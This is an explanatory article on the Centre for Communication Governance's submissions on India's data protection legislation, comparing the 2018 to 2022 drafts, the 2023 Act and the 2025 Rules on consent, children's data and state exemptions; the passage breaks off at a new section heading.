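# The Centre for Communication Governance's submissions on India's personal data protection laws

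## CCG, the successive bills and its submissions

The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) is a research centre on technology law and policy at National Law University Delhi, a public university. India had no general law on personal data when CCG began work in 2013. Parliament passed one in August 2023, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (the Act), after four earlier versions. The rules needed to apply the Act followed in November 2025. CCG commented on this legislation from the first consultation paper in 2017 to the draft rules in 2025.

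CCG says it has received money from foundations (including MacArthur, Hewlett and the Omidyar Network), the United Nations Development Programme and government departments. These departments include the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which wrote the 2022 version of the bill and the rules under the Act, so CCG has taken money from the body whose texts it criticises. CCG's list of funders does not include amounts. Still, its 2022 submission does not appear deferential, since it asked MeitY to delete one clause and rework many others.

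The centre routinely comments on official drafts. For 2019 and 2020 alone it lists thirteen formal submissions, three of them to MeitY and others to the defence ministry, the National Health Authority, the government's policy institute NITI Aayog and United Nations bodies. CCG reports that the telecom regulator used language from one of its submissions in regulations on differential pricing, part of India's net neutrality debate. It also reports that lawyers relied on its research in *Shreya Singhal*, the case in which the Supreme Court struck down a provision of the Information Technology Act that restricted online speech. CCG does not claim similar influence on the data protection bills.

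### Why India needed a statute

On 24 August 2017, nine judges of the Supreme Court held in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that the constitution protects privacy as part of the right to life and liberty, rejecting the government's argument that no such right existed. The case arose from a challenge to Aadhaar, the national identity number tied to fingerprints and iris scans, but the ruling applied much more widely. It pointed to a need for legislation for two reasons. Fundamental rights primarily bind the state, so a customer whose bank or phone company misuses her data needs a statute to rely on. The ruling also allows the state to intrude on privacy only under a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. The court recommended a statutory framework for personal information, as Smitha Krishna Prasad, a lawyer at CCG, recounted in Businessworld the following year.

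Before the Act, the Information Technology Act of 2000 governed the use of personal data, according to PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi organisation that briefs members of Parliament. In its 22-page *Comments to Telecom Regulatory Authority of India’s Consultation Paper on Privacy*, dated 15 November 2017, CCG wrote of "an immediate need for better laws" in telecoms and other sectors.

By then, MeitY had given the job of designing a law to a committee of experts under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge. The committee introduced the terms that every later version kept. Lawyers in Europe call the person whom the data is about a "data subject" and the organisation that decides what to do with it a "data controller", and speakers at the committee's hearing in January 2018 still talked of controllers. The committee's final report changed the terms. The committee had to balance the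 individual's interest in her data against the interest of the company that holds it, and according to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, it concluded that the law should treat their relationship as fiduciary. In law, a fiduciary holds power over another person's affairs and must use it in that person's interest, as a trustee does.

The Act therefore uses two main terms. The data principal is the individual to whom the personal data relates (for a child, the term includes the parents or lawful guardian). The data fiduciary is whoever decides, alone or with others, the purpose and means of processing. When a hospital keeps a patient's records, the patient is the principal and the hospital is the fiduciary. Both public bodies and companies can be fiduciaries.

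### The stages and what CCG filed

| Date | Stage | CCG's formal input |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2017 | White paper of the Srikrishna Committee | Oral remarks by Smitha Krishna Prasad at the Delhi hearing, 5 January 2018; written comments, restated in the 2022 submission |
| 27 July 2018 | 2018 draft, by the same committee | Comments, restated in the 2022 submission |
| 11 December 2019 | 2019 Bill, introduced in Parliament | None in CCG's own list for 2019 and 2020 |
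| 16 December 2021 | Joint committee's report, with its rewritten 2021 Bill | No call for comments |
| August 2022 | Government withdraws the bill | No call for comments |
| 18 November 2022 | 2022 draft, by MeitY | 52-page submission to MeitY by five authors, December 2022 |
| August 2023 | The Act | No call for comments |
| January 2025 | Draft Rules, by MeitY | Comments to MeitY, early 2025; CCG's announcement names no authors |
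| November 2025 | Final Rules | No call for comments |

The white paper contained 231 questions for the public, according to the *Justice B.N. Srikrishna Committee report* by SFLC.in, a legal organisation that works on digital rights. The committee seemed to lean towards a middle path between the European and American approaches. In NewsClick's *Srikrishna Committee Releases White Paper on Data Protection, Raises Pertinent Questions*, Prasad credited the paper with covering a broad range of the issues that data protection laws elsewhere address.

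CCG's objections at this stage were about procedure. The committee held its Delhi hearing on 5 January 2018, although written answers were not due until 31 January. Nikhil Pahwa, the founder of the technology policy site MediaNama, took paraphrased notes that day, which Krishnaswamy (2018) reposted. According to these notes, Prasad said that CCG had only "very limited comments", which she used to address the consultation itself. She asked the committee to be open and transparent and to include members from civil society. She also objected to the short notice and wanted further hearings after the written submissions had come in, a sequence the Law Commission of India had used.

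The order matters because a hearing held first lets a committee collect opinions, while one held afterwards lets people test each other's arguments and the committee's reaction to them. CCG made the point rather mildly, and other speakers wanted much the same. Apar Gupta, a lawyer, asked for a round of counter-comments followed by a consultation in person. Usha Ramanathan, a legal scholar and long-standing critic of Aadhaar, complained that supporters of the identity project dominated the committee.

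Prasad noted in Businessworld in August 2018, after the committee's report was out, that the committee had disclosed neither the number nor the nature of the comments it received. CCG's 2022 submission restates its written answers to the committee and its comments on the 2018 draft, and is the source for the content of both. A CCG programme manager also argued in the Deccan Herald that the 2018 draft could have gone further on surveillance, "even if it was to just provide us more information" about how personal data might be used for that purpose.

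It is unclear whether CCG made a submission on the 2019 Bill. Parliament sent the bill to a joint committee of both houses, which invited written memoranda within three weeks (NDTV, 2020). CCG's list of formal inputs for those two years has nothing on the bill, though the centre presents the list as a selection. The list does include, among press articles, a piece by Prasad on children's data under the bill, which MediaNama published on 16 January 2020. It also includes a submission to MeitY later that year on non-personal data, meaning data that does not identify anyone. The joint committee soon decided that one law should cover both personal and non-personal data.

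The committee asked for six extensions, changed its membership twice and met 78 times, according to Nasscom (2021), the association of India's software industry. Eight members dissented from its report. The report's appendices list 26 parties that gave oral evidence and 234 that sent written submissions, so checking them would settle whether CCG was among them. SFLC.in's *FAQ on Joint Parliamentary Committee on Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* names at least one law school that was invited, NUJS, a national law university in West Bengal.

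### The submission of December 2022

In August 2022 the government withdrew the 2019 Bill, citing the joint committee's 81 amendments and its recommendations for a broader legal framework. Three months later MeitY published a new draft with 30 clauses, compared with 98 in the 2019 Bill. The draft left much to delegated legislation, meaning rules the government would write later under powers the statute gave it.

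MeitY first allowed a month for comments, until 17 December. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comments to the Draft India Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* (2023) records that the ministry then extended the deadline to 2 January 2023. Commenters had to register on MyGov, a government portal, and enter their remarks against particular chapters or clauses. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2022), a digital rights group, called the registration a significant hurdle because many people would not want to sign up to a government site to criticise a government bill. The form also made it much harder to object to the design of the law than to single clauses.

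CCG's 52-page submission, written by five authors, goes through the draft clause by clause. It also sets the centre's comments on the white paper and the earlier bills beside those on the new text, which makes it the closest thing to a full collection of the centre's views. The copy in circulation is a repost, but it is consistent with the account MediaNama (2022) published during the consultation.

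MediaNama grouped CCG's proposals under five headings. On the duties of companies, CCG wanted the law to restore general principles such as purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose for which it was collected) and to require fuller notices. On consent, it asked for a clear definition and for safeguards around "deemed consent", the draft's term for when an organisation could process data without asking. On children, it proposed that their best interests govern all processing and that the need for a parent's permission depend on the service's risk. On individual rights, it sought the return of data portability (the right to take one's data to another provider) and the removal of the clause that imposed duties on data principals. On the Data Protection Board of India (the Board), which would hear complaints and impose penalties, it proposed a selection committee that included judges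 to secure the Board's independence. MediaNama's summary leaves out the submission's discussion of exemptions for the state.

The phrase "bring back" recurs in that summary. In much of the submission, CCG was asking MeitY to restore provisions from earlier versions that the Srikrishna Committee or Parliament had already worked through, including detailed notices, a fuller definition of consent, portability and a proper regulator, the Data Protection Authority. These requests were modest in that the drafting already existed, but they were hard to grant because MeitY had cut the bill down on purpose.

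In its consultation notice, MeitY said it would keep submissions confidential and publish none of them so that people would comment freely. No public reply to CCG's submission could therefore be expected. Outsiders could compare what commenters had asked for with what the ministry did only where a body such as CCG released its own text. Any claim that a particular comment changed the Act has to rest on a comparison of wording, and similar wording can have other causes because dozens of organisations commented and several wanted the same things.

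### The Act, the Rules and the dates on which they apply

The government introduced the 2023 bill in early August without first publishing it for comment, and no parliamentary committee examined it. Both houses passed it within about a week. CCG's next opportunity to make a submission did not come until the draft Rules in January 2025.

CCG has published a short description of its comments on the draft Rules. *Comments on the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* welcomes the move to put the Act into operation but identifies "critical gaps" in the provisions on children's data, notice, data retention, consent managers (intermediaries through which a person can give, review and withdraw consent) and exemptions for state agencies. The announcement lists the subjects of CCG's comments but not the arguments. The Centre for Cyber Laws, a separate body at the same university, also filed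 comments on the draft Rules, and the two centres are easy to confuse.

CCG also asked for the final Rules to come soon and with a clear timeline. It got the timeline, at least, when the government notified the Rules in mid-November 2025 and set out three steps for bringing the Act and the Rules into force. The first step took effect at once and covered the definitions, the provisions establishing the Board, the government's power to make rules, and an amendment to the Right to Information Act, under which citizens request official records. The provisions on registering and supervising consent managers followed a year later, in November 2026. The remaining provisions take effect eighteen months after notification, in mid-May 2027.

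The remaining provisions make up most of the law. They cover notice and consent, security safeguards, data breach reporting, special rules for children, the rights to access, correct and erase one's data, and penalties for violations. On this timetable, a company that collects personal data in December 2026 has none of these duties to its customers under the Act, and the older provisions of the Information Technology Act still apply to it. So far, consent managers are the only private businesses with obligations under the new law.

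## Notice, consent, children's data and individual rights

Under the Act, a company that wants personal data usually starts by asking for consent and explaining what data it wants and why. The person can agree or refuse, and anyone who agrees can withdraw consent later. The company must eventually delete the data. CCG's 2022 submission proposed changes to the draft law at each of these steps.

### What the notice has to contain

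The 2022 draft required an itemised notice describing the data and the purpose of the processing. CCG proposed six additions, partly to return to the 2019 Bill, which required companies to disclose much more, including who else would receive the data and how long they would keep it. Such details can determine whether a person consents. For example, a woman may agree to a health app using her symptoms to remind her of appointments but not to an insurer receiving them, and the 2022 draft did not require the notice to mention the insurer.

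The Government of India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* and MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* restored some of the older items.

| The notice must cover | 2019 Bill | 2022 draft | Act and final Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data and the purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the goods, services or uses involved |
| How to withdraw consent | Yes | No | Yes |
| How to exercise one's rights | Yes | No | Yes |
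| How to complain to the regulator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who will receive the data | Yes | No | No |
| Transfers abroad | Yes | No | No |
| How long the company will keep the data | Yes | No | No |

The Act lets a person ask a company to name every organisation it shared her data with, so she can usually find out afterwards who received it, but this does not help her when she is deciding whether to agree.

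The notice must also make sense on its own, so a company cannot scatter it through its terms of service. The *Explanatory Note DPDP Rules 2025*, which accompanied the draft Rules, describes it as "clear, standalone, and understandable". The Centre for Communication Governance still listed notice among the gaps in the draft. In its *Submission on the Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, the non-profit IT for Change also wanted the notice to include more elements. Karthika Rajmohan of the Internet Freedom Foundation told the news site Scroll that the draft left companies to decide how to give notice.

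Verma's *From Draft To Reality* (2026) compared the draft and final Rules rule by rule and found no change to the rule on notice. The final Rules take effect in stages. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton, had requested this, particularly for verifiable consent and consent managers, according to Hunton's *CIPL Submits Response to India’s Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*.

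### Agreement and withdrawal

The 2022 draft required consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. CCG wanted the law to require separate consent for each purpose. Otherwise, a shop could use a single button to get consent for delivery, market research and advertising, and a customer who wanted delivery would have to accept the other two.

The Act does not expressly require separate consent, but it requires consent to be unconditional and limits it to the data necessary for the stated purpose. In one of the Act's illustrations, a patient agrees to let a telemedicine app use her data for its services and read her phone contacts. Her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app does not need them to provide telemedicine. This limit protects people who click through without reading, which separate consent would not do.

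The Act defines the purpose as whatever the company wrote in its notice. If a telemedicine app also lists "finding friends who use the service" as a purpose, it can argue that it needs the patient's contacts. If the Act required separate consent for each purpose, the patient could refuse that one and still see the doctor. The Data Protection Board may interpret the word "unconditional" as giving patients this right, but the provision does not take effect until May 2027.

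The 2022 draft allowed a person to withdraw her consent at any time, as easily as she had given it, but made her bear the consequences. Under the 2019 Bill, she bore the legal consequences only if she withdrew "without any valid reason". CCG asked for withdrawal to carry no consequences. If withdrawing costs money or means losing something unrelated, people will stay, and their continued consent is hardly voluntary.

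The Act kept the substance of the 2022 wording, though its illustration is fairly mild. A shopper who withdraws consent may lose the ability to place new orders, but the shop must still be able to deliver what she has already paid for. Some such consequences are unavoidable, since no shop can deliver without an address, and CCG's amendment would have been hard to apply literally. A ban on penalties unrelated to the missing data would have met the concern, but the Act has no such ban beyond the general requirement that consent be free and unconditional.

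Once a person withdraws consent, the company must stop processing within "a reasonable time" and make its contractors stop too, unless a law requires or allows the processing without her consent. If she and the company later disagree about whether she consented, the company must prove that she received a notice and agreed.

### How long a company may keep the data

The 2022 draft let companies keep personal data for as long as they needed it for "legal or business purposes". CCG wanted the reference to business purposes removed. A company can find a business purpose for almost any old record, such as studying its former customers, so the exception could have made the limit on keeping data ineffective.

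The Act drops the reference. A company must erase personal data when the person withdraws consent or when it can reasonably assume that the purpose is over, whichever comes first. The only exception is data that a law requires the company to keep. A marketplace that has helped someone sell her used car must delete her data after the sale, while a bank may have to keep identity records for ten years after she closes her account. On this point, the Act closely matches CCG's request.

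The Rules also require online shops and social media services with at least 20 million registered users in India, and gaming services with at least 5 million, to delete a user's data after three years without contact. These platforms must warn the user at least 48 hours before deletion, and they may keep the data she needs to access her account or any stored credit. The rule sets a deadline for deletion, although Scroll reported the draft version as a duty to store data for three years.

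MeitY then added a clause to the final Rules that works against all this. It requires every company to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least one year from the date of processing. The purposes, listed in a schedule on government access to data, include national security and the performance of any function under law. In MeitY's illustration, a customer, X, buys an e-book, and the platform must keep her order details and personal data for a year "even if X deletes her account".

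Verma reproduces the draft rule, which has no such clause. CCG listed data retention among its concerns in early 2025, but it could not have commented on this requirement because MeitY had not yet published it. Companies can no longer freely keep data for their own purposes, and they must now retain it for the state's use.

### Why CCG wanted more than consent

CCG did not believe that better notices and stricter consent would be enough, for two reasons. First, people face most consent requests in standard-form contracts. The company writes the terms, the customer cannot change them, and often every competitor offers much the same terms. Second, the company has more information than the customer. It knows what it can infer from the data and whom it deals with, while the customer sees one screen for a few seconds. A longer notice does little about either problem.

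CCG therefore wanted the law to include general principles that bind a company regardless of what the customer has agreed to. Besides purpose limitation, it asked for storage limitation, which means deleting the data once the purpose has ended, and accountability, which requires the company to be responsible for its compliance and able to demonstrate it.

The government says the law already works this way. The Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) lists seven principles the Act is based on, including these three. No section of the Act sets them out as general duties, but several apply parts of them. The erasure rule is a form of storage limitation. A company is responsible for compliance "irrespective of any agreement to the contrary", so it cannot use a standard-form contract to avoid that responsibility. If an insurer's customer agrees to waive her right to complain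 to the Board, that part of her consent is invalid.

The gaps are in situations that no specific section covers. For example, the limit to necessary data is part of the definition of consent, and the Act has no equivalent limit for data that a person volunteers without a consent request, one of the grounds that replaced deemed consent. A general principle could have guided the Board in that situation. The government may also exempt classes of companies, including startups, from the duties to give notice and erase data.

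CCG wanted the 2022 draft to define "harm" more broadly and leave the definition open-ended, so that the law could cover injuries its drafters had not foreseen. The draft limited the term to bodily harm, distortion or theft of identity, harassment, and preventing lawful gain or causing significant loss. The 2019 Bill had also counted humiliation, discrimination and unexpected surveillance. Human Rights Watch, in *Protect Children in the Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* (2022), also found the list too narrow, because misuse of a child's data may hurt her only years later and in ways that are hard to trace.

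An open definition makes it harder for companies to know in advance what the law forbids. Parliament avoided the choice by dropping the definition. When the government decides which companies should have extra duties, it now considers the "risk to the rights" of individuals instead of the risk of harm mentioned in the 2022 draft. The new wording is arguably broader, but it gives the Board little guidance.

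CCG also asked MeitY to bring back the category of "sensitive personal data". In the 2019 Bill, this category included health, financial and biometric data, sexual orientation, caste and religious belief, and companies that relied on consent to process such data needed explicit consent. The argument for the category is that some data does more harm than other data when leaked, such as a diagnosis that leads to someone losing her job. The argument against it is that ordinary data can also reveal sensitive facts, as when a list of purchases shows that a customer is pregnant. The Act applies one standard to all personal data, and the government considers sensitivity only as one factor when it selects companies for extra duties.

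### Access, erasure, portability and consent managers

The Act gives people rights to access, correct and erase their data, but only data they consented to share or volunteered. Human Rights Watch objected that the 2022 draft let a person have data erased only once the company no longer needed it for the original purpose. The Act puts a similar limit on erasure requests. Withdrawing consent is the more useful route because it separately obliges the company to erase the data, subject to the one-year rule.

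Some official descriptions overstate these rights. The Press Information Bureau tells citizens that they can ask for a copy of their data, while the Act entitles them to a summary. The Bureau also promises an answer to every request within ninety days, but the corresponding rule sets that limit for grievances and sets no deadline for requests.

The 2019 Bill included a right to data portability, which the 2022 draft left out. CCG argued for its return, but the Act does not include it. Portability lets a customer take a copy of her transaction history, rather than a summary, to a new bank in a format that its computers can read. This helps individuals and makes it easier for new firms to compete, although companies have to spend money building the systems.

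CCG also sought a right to object to direct marketing, without success. In the European Union, a person can object and make a company stop using her data for direct marketing, whatever the company's legal basis for using it. An adult in India has to withdraw her consent instead. That works well if the company asked for marketing consent separately, but badly if one agreement covers both the marketing and a service she wants to keep.

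Consent managers may do part of what a right to data portability would have done. The final Rules give the example of a customer who wants one bank to see her statements from another. She uses the consent manager's platform to approve the request and instruct the other bank to send them. Both banks must be on the platform, but neither the Act nor the Rules expressly require them to join.

A consent manager could learn a lot about a person because it manages her consent for many companies. CCG asked for safeguards in 2022, when the draft left most details to later rules. The Rules now require a consent manager to be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, to act in a fiduciary capacity towards the individual, and to avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want her data. It must be unable to read the data that passes through its platform, must keep records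 of consent for at least seven years, and cannot be sold without the Board's approval.

The draft Rules contained the same conditions, and the Centre for Communication Governance still considered the provisions on consent managers incomplete. Verma found that MeitY left these provisions unchanged. The Rules do not regulate whom consent managers may charge or how much.

### Children's data

The 2022 draft and the Act define a child as anyone under 18. A company needs a parent's verifiable consent before it processes a child's data, and it may not track children, monitor their behaviour or target advertising at them. The age threshold is high by international standards. European Union members set the age for consent to online services between 13 and 16, and the main US federal law on children's online privacy covers children under 13.

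CCG wanted an approach graded by the risk of the service, and a return to the 2019 Bill's rule that companies act in the child's best interests. The Act instead forbids processing that is likely to have a "detrimental effect on the well-being of a child". A company can comply by avoiding harm, whereas a best-interests rule would also require it to consider what the child gains from the service.

CCG gave the example of an app that teaches mathematics without profiling pupils, meaning that it does not analyse their behaviour to predict or influence what they do. Under the 2022 draft, a 17-year-old would have needed a parent's verified consent to use the app, just as they would to join a social network, unless the government exempted such apps through later rules. CCG's proposal would classify the app as low-risk, so a 17-year-old could presumably sign up without a parent, but the company would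 still have to act in the child's best interests.

Under the Act and the final Rules, a pupil still needs a parent's consent to use the app. The app must let the parent identify herself and then check that she is an identifiable adult. If she already has an account with reliable details, the app can use those. Otherwise, it needs proof of her identity and age, or a virtual token that stands in for them, which she can supply through a service such as DigiLocker, the government's digital document wallet. An app that otherwise needs little more than a pupil's name and test scores therefore also handles her parent's identity details.

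The Rules exempt educational institutions, but the exemption may not help educational apps. The definition covers "an institution of learning that imparts education", which fits a school better than a software company. The exemption is also limited to tracking and behavioural monitoring for educational activities or safety. Read literally, it helps a school that monitors its pupils but does little for an app that does no monitoring. The same schedule lets a child open an email account without a parent's consent, although strangers can contact a child more easily by email than through an algebra exercise.

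The other exemption is closer to what CCG wanted because it ties the rule to risk. The government may lower the age for a company if it is satisfied that the company processes children's data in a "verifiably safe" manner. But the government decides company by company, and the Rules set no criteria. A large firm with lawyers in Delhi is more likely to obtain this exemption than the maker of a small mathematics app.

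Supporters of a single age can cite other Indian laws. The law firm Bird & Bird points out that only adults can enter into contracts in India, so a parent has to accept an app's terms of service anyway. BNB Legal's *Regulation of Children’s Data under DPDP Act* adds that the age of 18 is consistent with other Indian legislation. A single age is also easy to apply, and it gives companies no incentive to describe their services as low-risk. But the power to sign a contract is different from control over one's own data, which weakens the contract argument. On similar grounds, Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Parent Knows Best* questions whether the law should exclude children from these decisions entirely until they are 18.

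Human Rights Watch examined Diksha, an app that India's education ministry built and used as its main means of teaching school pupils online. The app could collect children's precise location, and it sent their personal data to Google for advertising. A parent or pupil would have seen little difference between Diksha and the harmless mathematics app in CCG's example, so a graded system depends on someone inspecting what the software does.

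Parental consent would not have helped with Diksha either, since pupils could not refuse to use it when they had no other way to attend lessons during the pandemic. Human Rights Watch concluded that all processing of children's data should have to be necessary and proportionate, regardless of consent. This is stricter than CCG's position, but it is based on the same doubt about consent. Both organisations also supported restoring the best-interests rule.

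By 2025 the law had set the age threshold at 18, and debate had moved to how companies should verify age. In *Parental Consent is a Conundrum for Online Child Safety*, the CCG researchers Kakkar, Mohan and Dash (2025) asked how a company would know that a user is a child. If the law requires companies to treat every user as a child until proven otherwise, every adult in India will have to show identification to use the internet. If the law lets companies rely on what users tell them, children will lie, sometimes with their parents' help. The researchers thought the second reading more likely and warned that it would let companies shift responsibility to parents instead of designing safer services.

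Kakkar and colleagues also doubted that Indian parents could carry out the role the draft gave them. They cited a report that only 38% of households are digitally literate, and noted that children often introduce their parents to online services and that families share devices. Girls already have less access to the internet than boys, and checks that depend on parents could widen the gap. As models, they pointed to the United Kingdom's guidance on checking ages in line with data protection principles, and to the privacy and security standards that the European Union, Australia and New Zealand set for digital identity systems.

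Other groups wanted different changes to the draft rules, according to The Hindu BusinessLine's *Stakeholders say draft DPDP rules could degrade children’s online experience* (2025). CUTS, a consumer organisation, asked that companies choose verification methods based on use, risk and cost, which resembles CCG's graded approach. Nasscom feared that a broad ban on tracking would stop websites from using a child's location to show her relevant content. The consultancy Space2Grow asked who would consent for children living in care homes or on the street, and suggested trusted institutions.

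The final Rules changed little here. They allow companies to track a child's real-time location for her safety, but not to tailor content. As Kakkar and colleagues had asked, they define more precisely who may issue the identity tokens, but they don't include the criteria the group wanted for choosing these bodies. Companies still have to check only that the person giving consent is an identifiable adult, not that the person is the child's parent, so an adult cousin with a valid identity document could pass the check.

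## Processing without consent and exemptions for the state

The duties to give notice and obtain consent apply only when an organisation needs permission to use personal data, and often it does not. A city council, for example, can use property owners' addresses to send tax bills without their consent, because many owners would refuse if that let them avoid the tax. Every version of India's law let organisations process some personal data without consent and exempted some state agencies from most or all of the law on grounds such as national security. In its 2022 submission, CCG asked for tighter limits on both.

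### From deemed consent to legitimate uses

Under the 2022 draft, a person was "deemed" to have consented to processing that was necessary on any of nine grounds, even if they had not agreed to it. Some grounds covered everyday situations, such as a restaurant using the name and number a customer gave to reserve a table. Others covered court orders, medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters and employment. A separate ground let the state process data to perform any function under any law, provide a service or benefit, or issue a certificate, licence or permit. Companies could rely on a list of "public interest" purposes, including credit scoring and debt recovery, and the government could add any other "fair and reasonable purpose" by rule.

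The draft required notice only when an organisation asked for consent, so an organisation relying on deemed consent did not have to tell the person anything. CCG wanted notice in these cases too, except in emergencies. For example, a state food department might compare its list of ration-card holders with electricity bills to find households that look too well off for subsidised grain. A family that shares a meter with its neighbours could explain the high bill if it knew about the comparison. Without notice, it may learn of the error only when the ration shop turns it away. The exception for emergencies would let a hospital treat an unconscious patient without waiting until she can read a notice.

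CCG also asked for a necessity test for each state function. The draft used the word "necessary" only once, at the start of the list of functions. A test for each function would make a department justify the data it collects for each task. To issue a driving licence, for example, a department needs the applicant's age and test result but not her caste.

The Act replaced deemed consent with the more accurately named "certain legitimate uses". It dropped the catch-all for fair and reasonable purposes and most of the public-interest list, though it kept mergers and the tracing of loan defaulters' assets as exemptions. Companies therefore have fewer grounds for processing personal data without consent.

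The Act instead gave the state more room to process data without consent. It removed the word "necessary" from the start of the list of grounds and added a ground for processing in the interest of sovereignty or national security. It also lets departments reuse data for other benefits. In one of its illustrations, a pregnant woman signs up for a maternity programme, and the government may then use her data to check whether she qualifies for any other prescribed benefit. This is a clear departure from purpose limitation, which CCG wanted as a general principle, although many women would welcome the check.

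The Rules bring back part of what CCG asked for. When a state body processes data for a subsidy, service, certificate or licence, it must process only the data it needs, tell the person about the processing and give her a contact who can answer questions. These standards do not extend to the state's other functions under law, such as collecting taxes or policing. For those functions, the Act does not require the state to give notice or show that the processing is necessary, and the person has no right of access.

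### The constitutional test and clause 18(2)

CCG measured the state's powers against the test in *Puttaswamy*: an intrusion on privacy needs a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. In September 2018 the Supreme Court ruled on the Aadhaar identity scheme itself, in the judgment known as *Puttaswamy II*, and broke proportionality into four stages:

1. The measure must have a legitimate goal.
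2. It must be a suitable means of reaching that goal.
3. No less restrictive alternative may be equally effective (necessity).
4. The measure must not burden the people affected disproportionately (balancing).

Clause 18(2) of the 2022 draft would have let the government exempt any "instrumentality of the State" from the law by notification. The government could have exempted, for example, an agency that combines phone, travel and bank records to look for terrorists.

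The notification would have had a legal basis, since Parliament would have granted the power to issue it, but the agency's work might not have had one. The Intelligence Bureau, India's main domestic intelligence agency, has no founding statute. Exempting such a body frees it from duties without specifying what data it may collect, about whom or with whose approval.

Preventing terrorism is a legitimate goal. The clause's permitted aims, including national security and public order, came almost directly from the constitution's list of grounds for restricting free speech, so most notifications would meet the requirement of a legitimate goal.

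Whether an exemption is suitable depends on the duty it removes. Telling a suspect that the agency holds her bank records could ruin an investigation, so an exemption from the duty to give notice serves the goal. Exempting the agency from securing its database against hackers does not serve that goal, and a leak would probably damage national security.

Necessity is harder to show. The clause did not require the government to consider alternatives. The government could have exempted the agency from notice alone, for particular investigations or for a fixed period, and required a judge or an independent body to review its work. It could reply that none of these is equally effective because narrow orders take time and may reveal what the agency is doing, which may be true of some operations.

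The number of people affected counts heavily at the balancing stage. The database would hold records of millions of travellers and bank customers who are not suspected of anything, and none of them could use the law against the agency.

CCG objected that clause 18(2) gave the government this power without requiring that its use be necessary or proportionate. Courts can review any notification even without such a requirement, but someone has to bring the case, and people rarely know that an intelligence agency holds their data. The draft also did not require the government to record its reasons, which a court would need to judge proportionality.

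### How the exemption widened

The earlier versions had such requirements.

| Version | Condition for the security exemption | What still bound the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | A law made by Parliament; processing "necessary for, and proportionate to" the security interest | Fair and reasonable processing; security safeguards |
| 2019 Bill | Government "satisfied that it is necessary or expedient"; written reasons | Any provisions the order left in place; safeguards and oversight set by rules |
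| 2021 Bill | As in 2019 | As in 2019, with a "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate" procedure |
| 2022 draft | Notification "in the interests of" security and the other listed aims | Any provisions the notification left in place |
| Act | Notification "in the interests of" the same aims | Nothing in the Act |

CCG's submission quotes the 2019 Bill as saying "necessary and expedient", but the bill's wording is "necessary or expedient", a phrase also used in India's laws on telephone tapping and online interception. The "or" would have let the government exempt an agency merely because doing so was convenient, without having to show necessity every time. The 2019 Bill therefore constrained the government less than CCG's version suggests. The main change came between 2018 and 2019, when the requirements of parliamentary approval and necessity were dropped. The 2022 draft then removed the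 requirement for written reasons and the promise of oversight.

The Act went slightly further than the 2022 draft. Once the government notifies an agency, no part of the Act applies to that agency's processing for the listed aims. If the agency passes records to the central government, the government's processing of them is also exempt.

A separate exemption covers preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting offences. The duty to secure the data still applies, and the exemption needs no notification. Bodies other than the police can use it, such as a bank investigating fraud. The 2018 draft required such processing to have a basis in legislation and to be necessary and proportionate, whereas the Act requires only that it be "in the interest of" the investigation.

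### The government's defence

The joint committee that examined the 2019 Bill concluded in 2021 that the Bill rightly let the state exempt itself, but that the state should use this power only in exceptional circumstances. It compared the clause to the reasonable restrictions that the constitution allows on other freedoms. Its main addition, the "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate" procedure, concerned how an exempt agency worked, not whether it should be exempt. Jairam Ramesh, an opposition member who dissented, wanted Parliament to approve each exemption or, failing that, the government to place its written reasons before both houses. The committee did not accept either proposal.

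Ministers defended the later versions with examples. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said in November 2022 that the government could access citizens' data only in exceptional circumstances such as national security, pandemics and natural disasters. In August 2023, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asked whether officials should stop to get consent after an earthquake, or whether police should get consent before catching an offender.

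Vaishnaw's examples of disasters and criminal investigations justify acting without consent, but they do not justify exempting an agency from every duty, including the duty to keep data secure. Both the 2022 draft and the Act have separate provisions for these situations, which would remain if Parliament deleted the power to exempt whole agencies.

Vaishnaw also said that the European Union's data protection regulation has sixteen exemptions and India's bill only four. The number of exemptions is a poor measure of how wide they are. European law leaves national security largely to member states, which helps the government's case. But member states can restrict data rights for other purposes only by legislation, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, much as the 2018 draft required.

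Parliament's standing committee on communications and information technology endorsed the government's approach in a report of 1 August 2023, two days before the government introduced the bill. Parliament had not referred the bill to the committee, and opposition members walked out of the meeting at which the committee adopted the report. The endorsement is therefore a poor substitute for line-by-line scrutiny.

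### How long the state may keep data, and what it may demand

Clause 18(4) of the 2022 draft exempted every state body from the duty to delete personal data once the data had served its purpose. CCG objected that this allowed the state to keep data indefinitely. The exemption did not require a security purpose or a notification, so it covered public hospitals, universities and municipal offices as well as intelligence agencies. A public hospital could have kept patient records that a private hospital would have had to delete.

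A list of exceptions would have protected public records that arguably should be kept for a long time, such as land titles and birth registers. *Puttaswamy II* also suggests that the constitution limits how long the state can keep records. In that case, the Court struck down a regulation that let the Aadhaar authority archive records of identity checks for five years, and allowed it to keep them for only six months.

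The Act kept and extended the exception. State bodies need not erase data on request, and they must correct it only if they use it to make a decision that affects the person. The Rules are stricter for subsidies, services and licences, where a department may keep data only for as long as it needs the data or another law requires.

Section 36 of the Act also lets the government require companies to provide information they hold. The Rules bar a company from telling the customer about a request if doing so could harm national security, unless the authorised official agrees, so an email provider might hand over a user's records without her ever finding out. The Rules do not require a judge's approval. In *Puttaswamy II*, the Court struck down a clause that let a senior official order the release of Aadhaar data for national security, and suggested that a judicial officer take part in such decisions.

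The final Rules did not resolve the Centre for Communication Governance's concern about exemptions for state agencies in the draft Rules. They contain no safeguards, time limits or review for agencies that the government exempts on security grounds, and the one-year retention rule increases the amount of data that officials can request.

### Companies, research and transfers abroad

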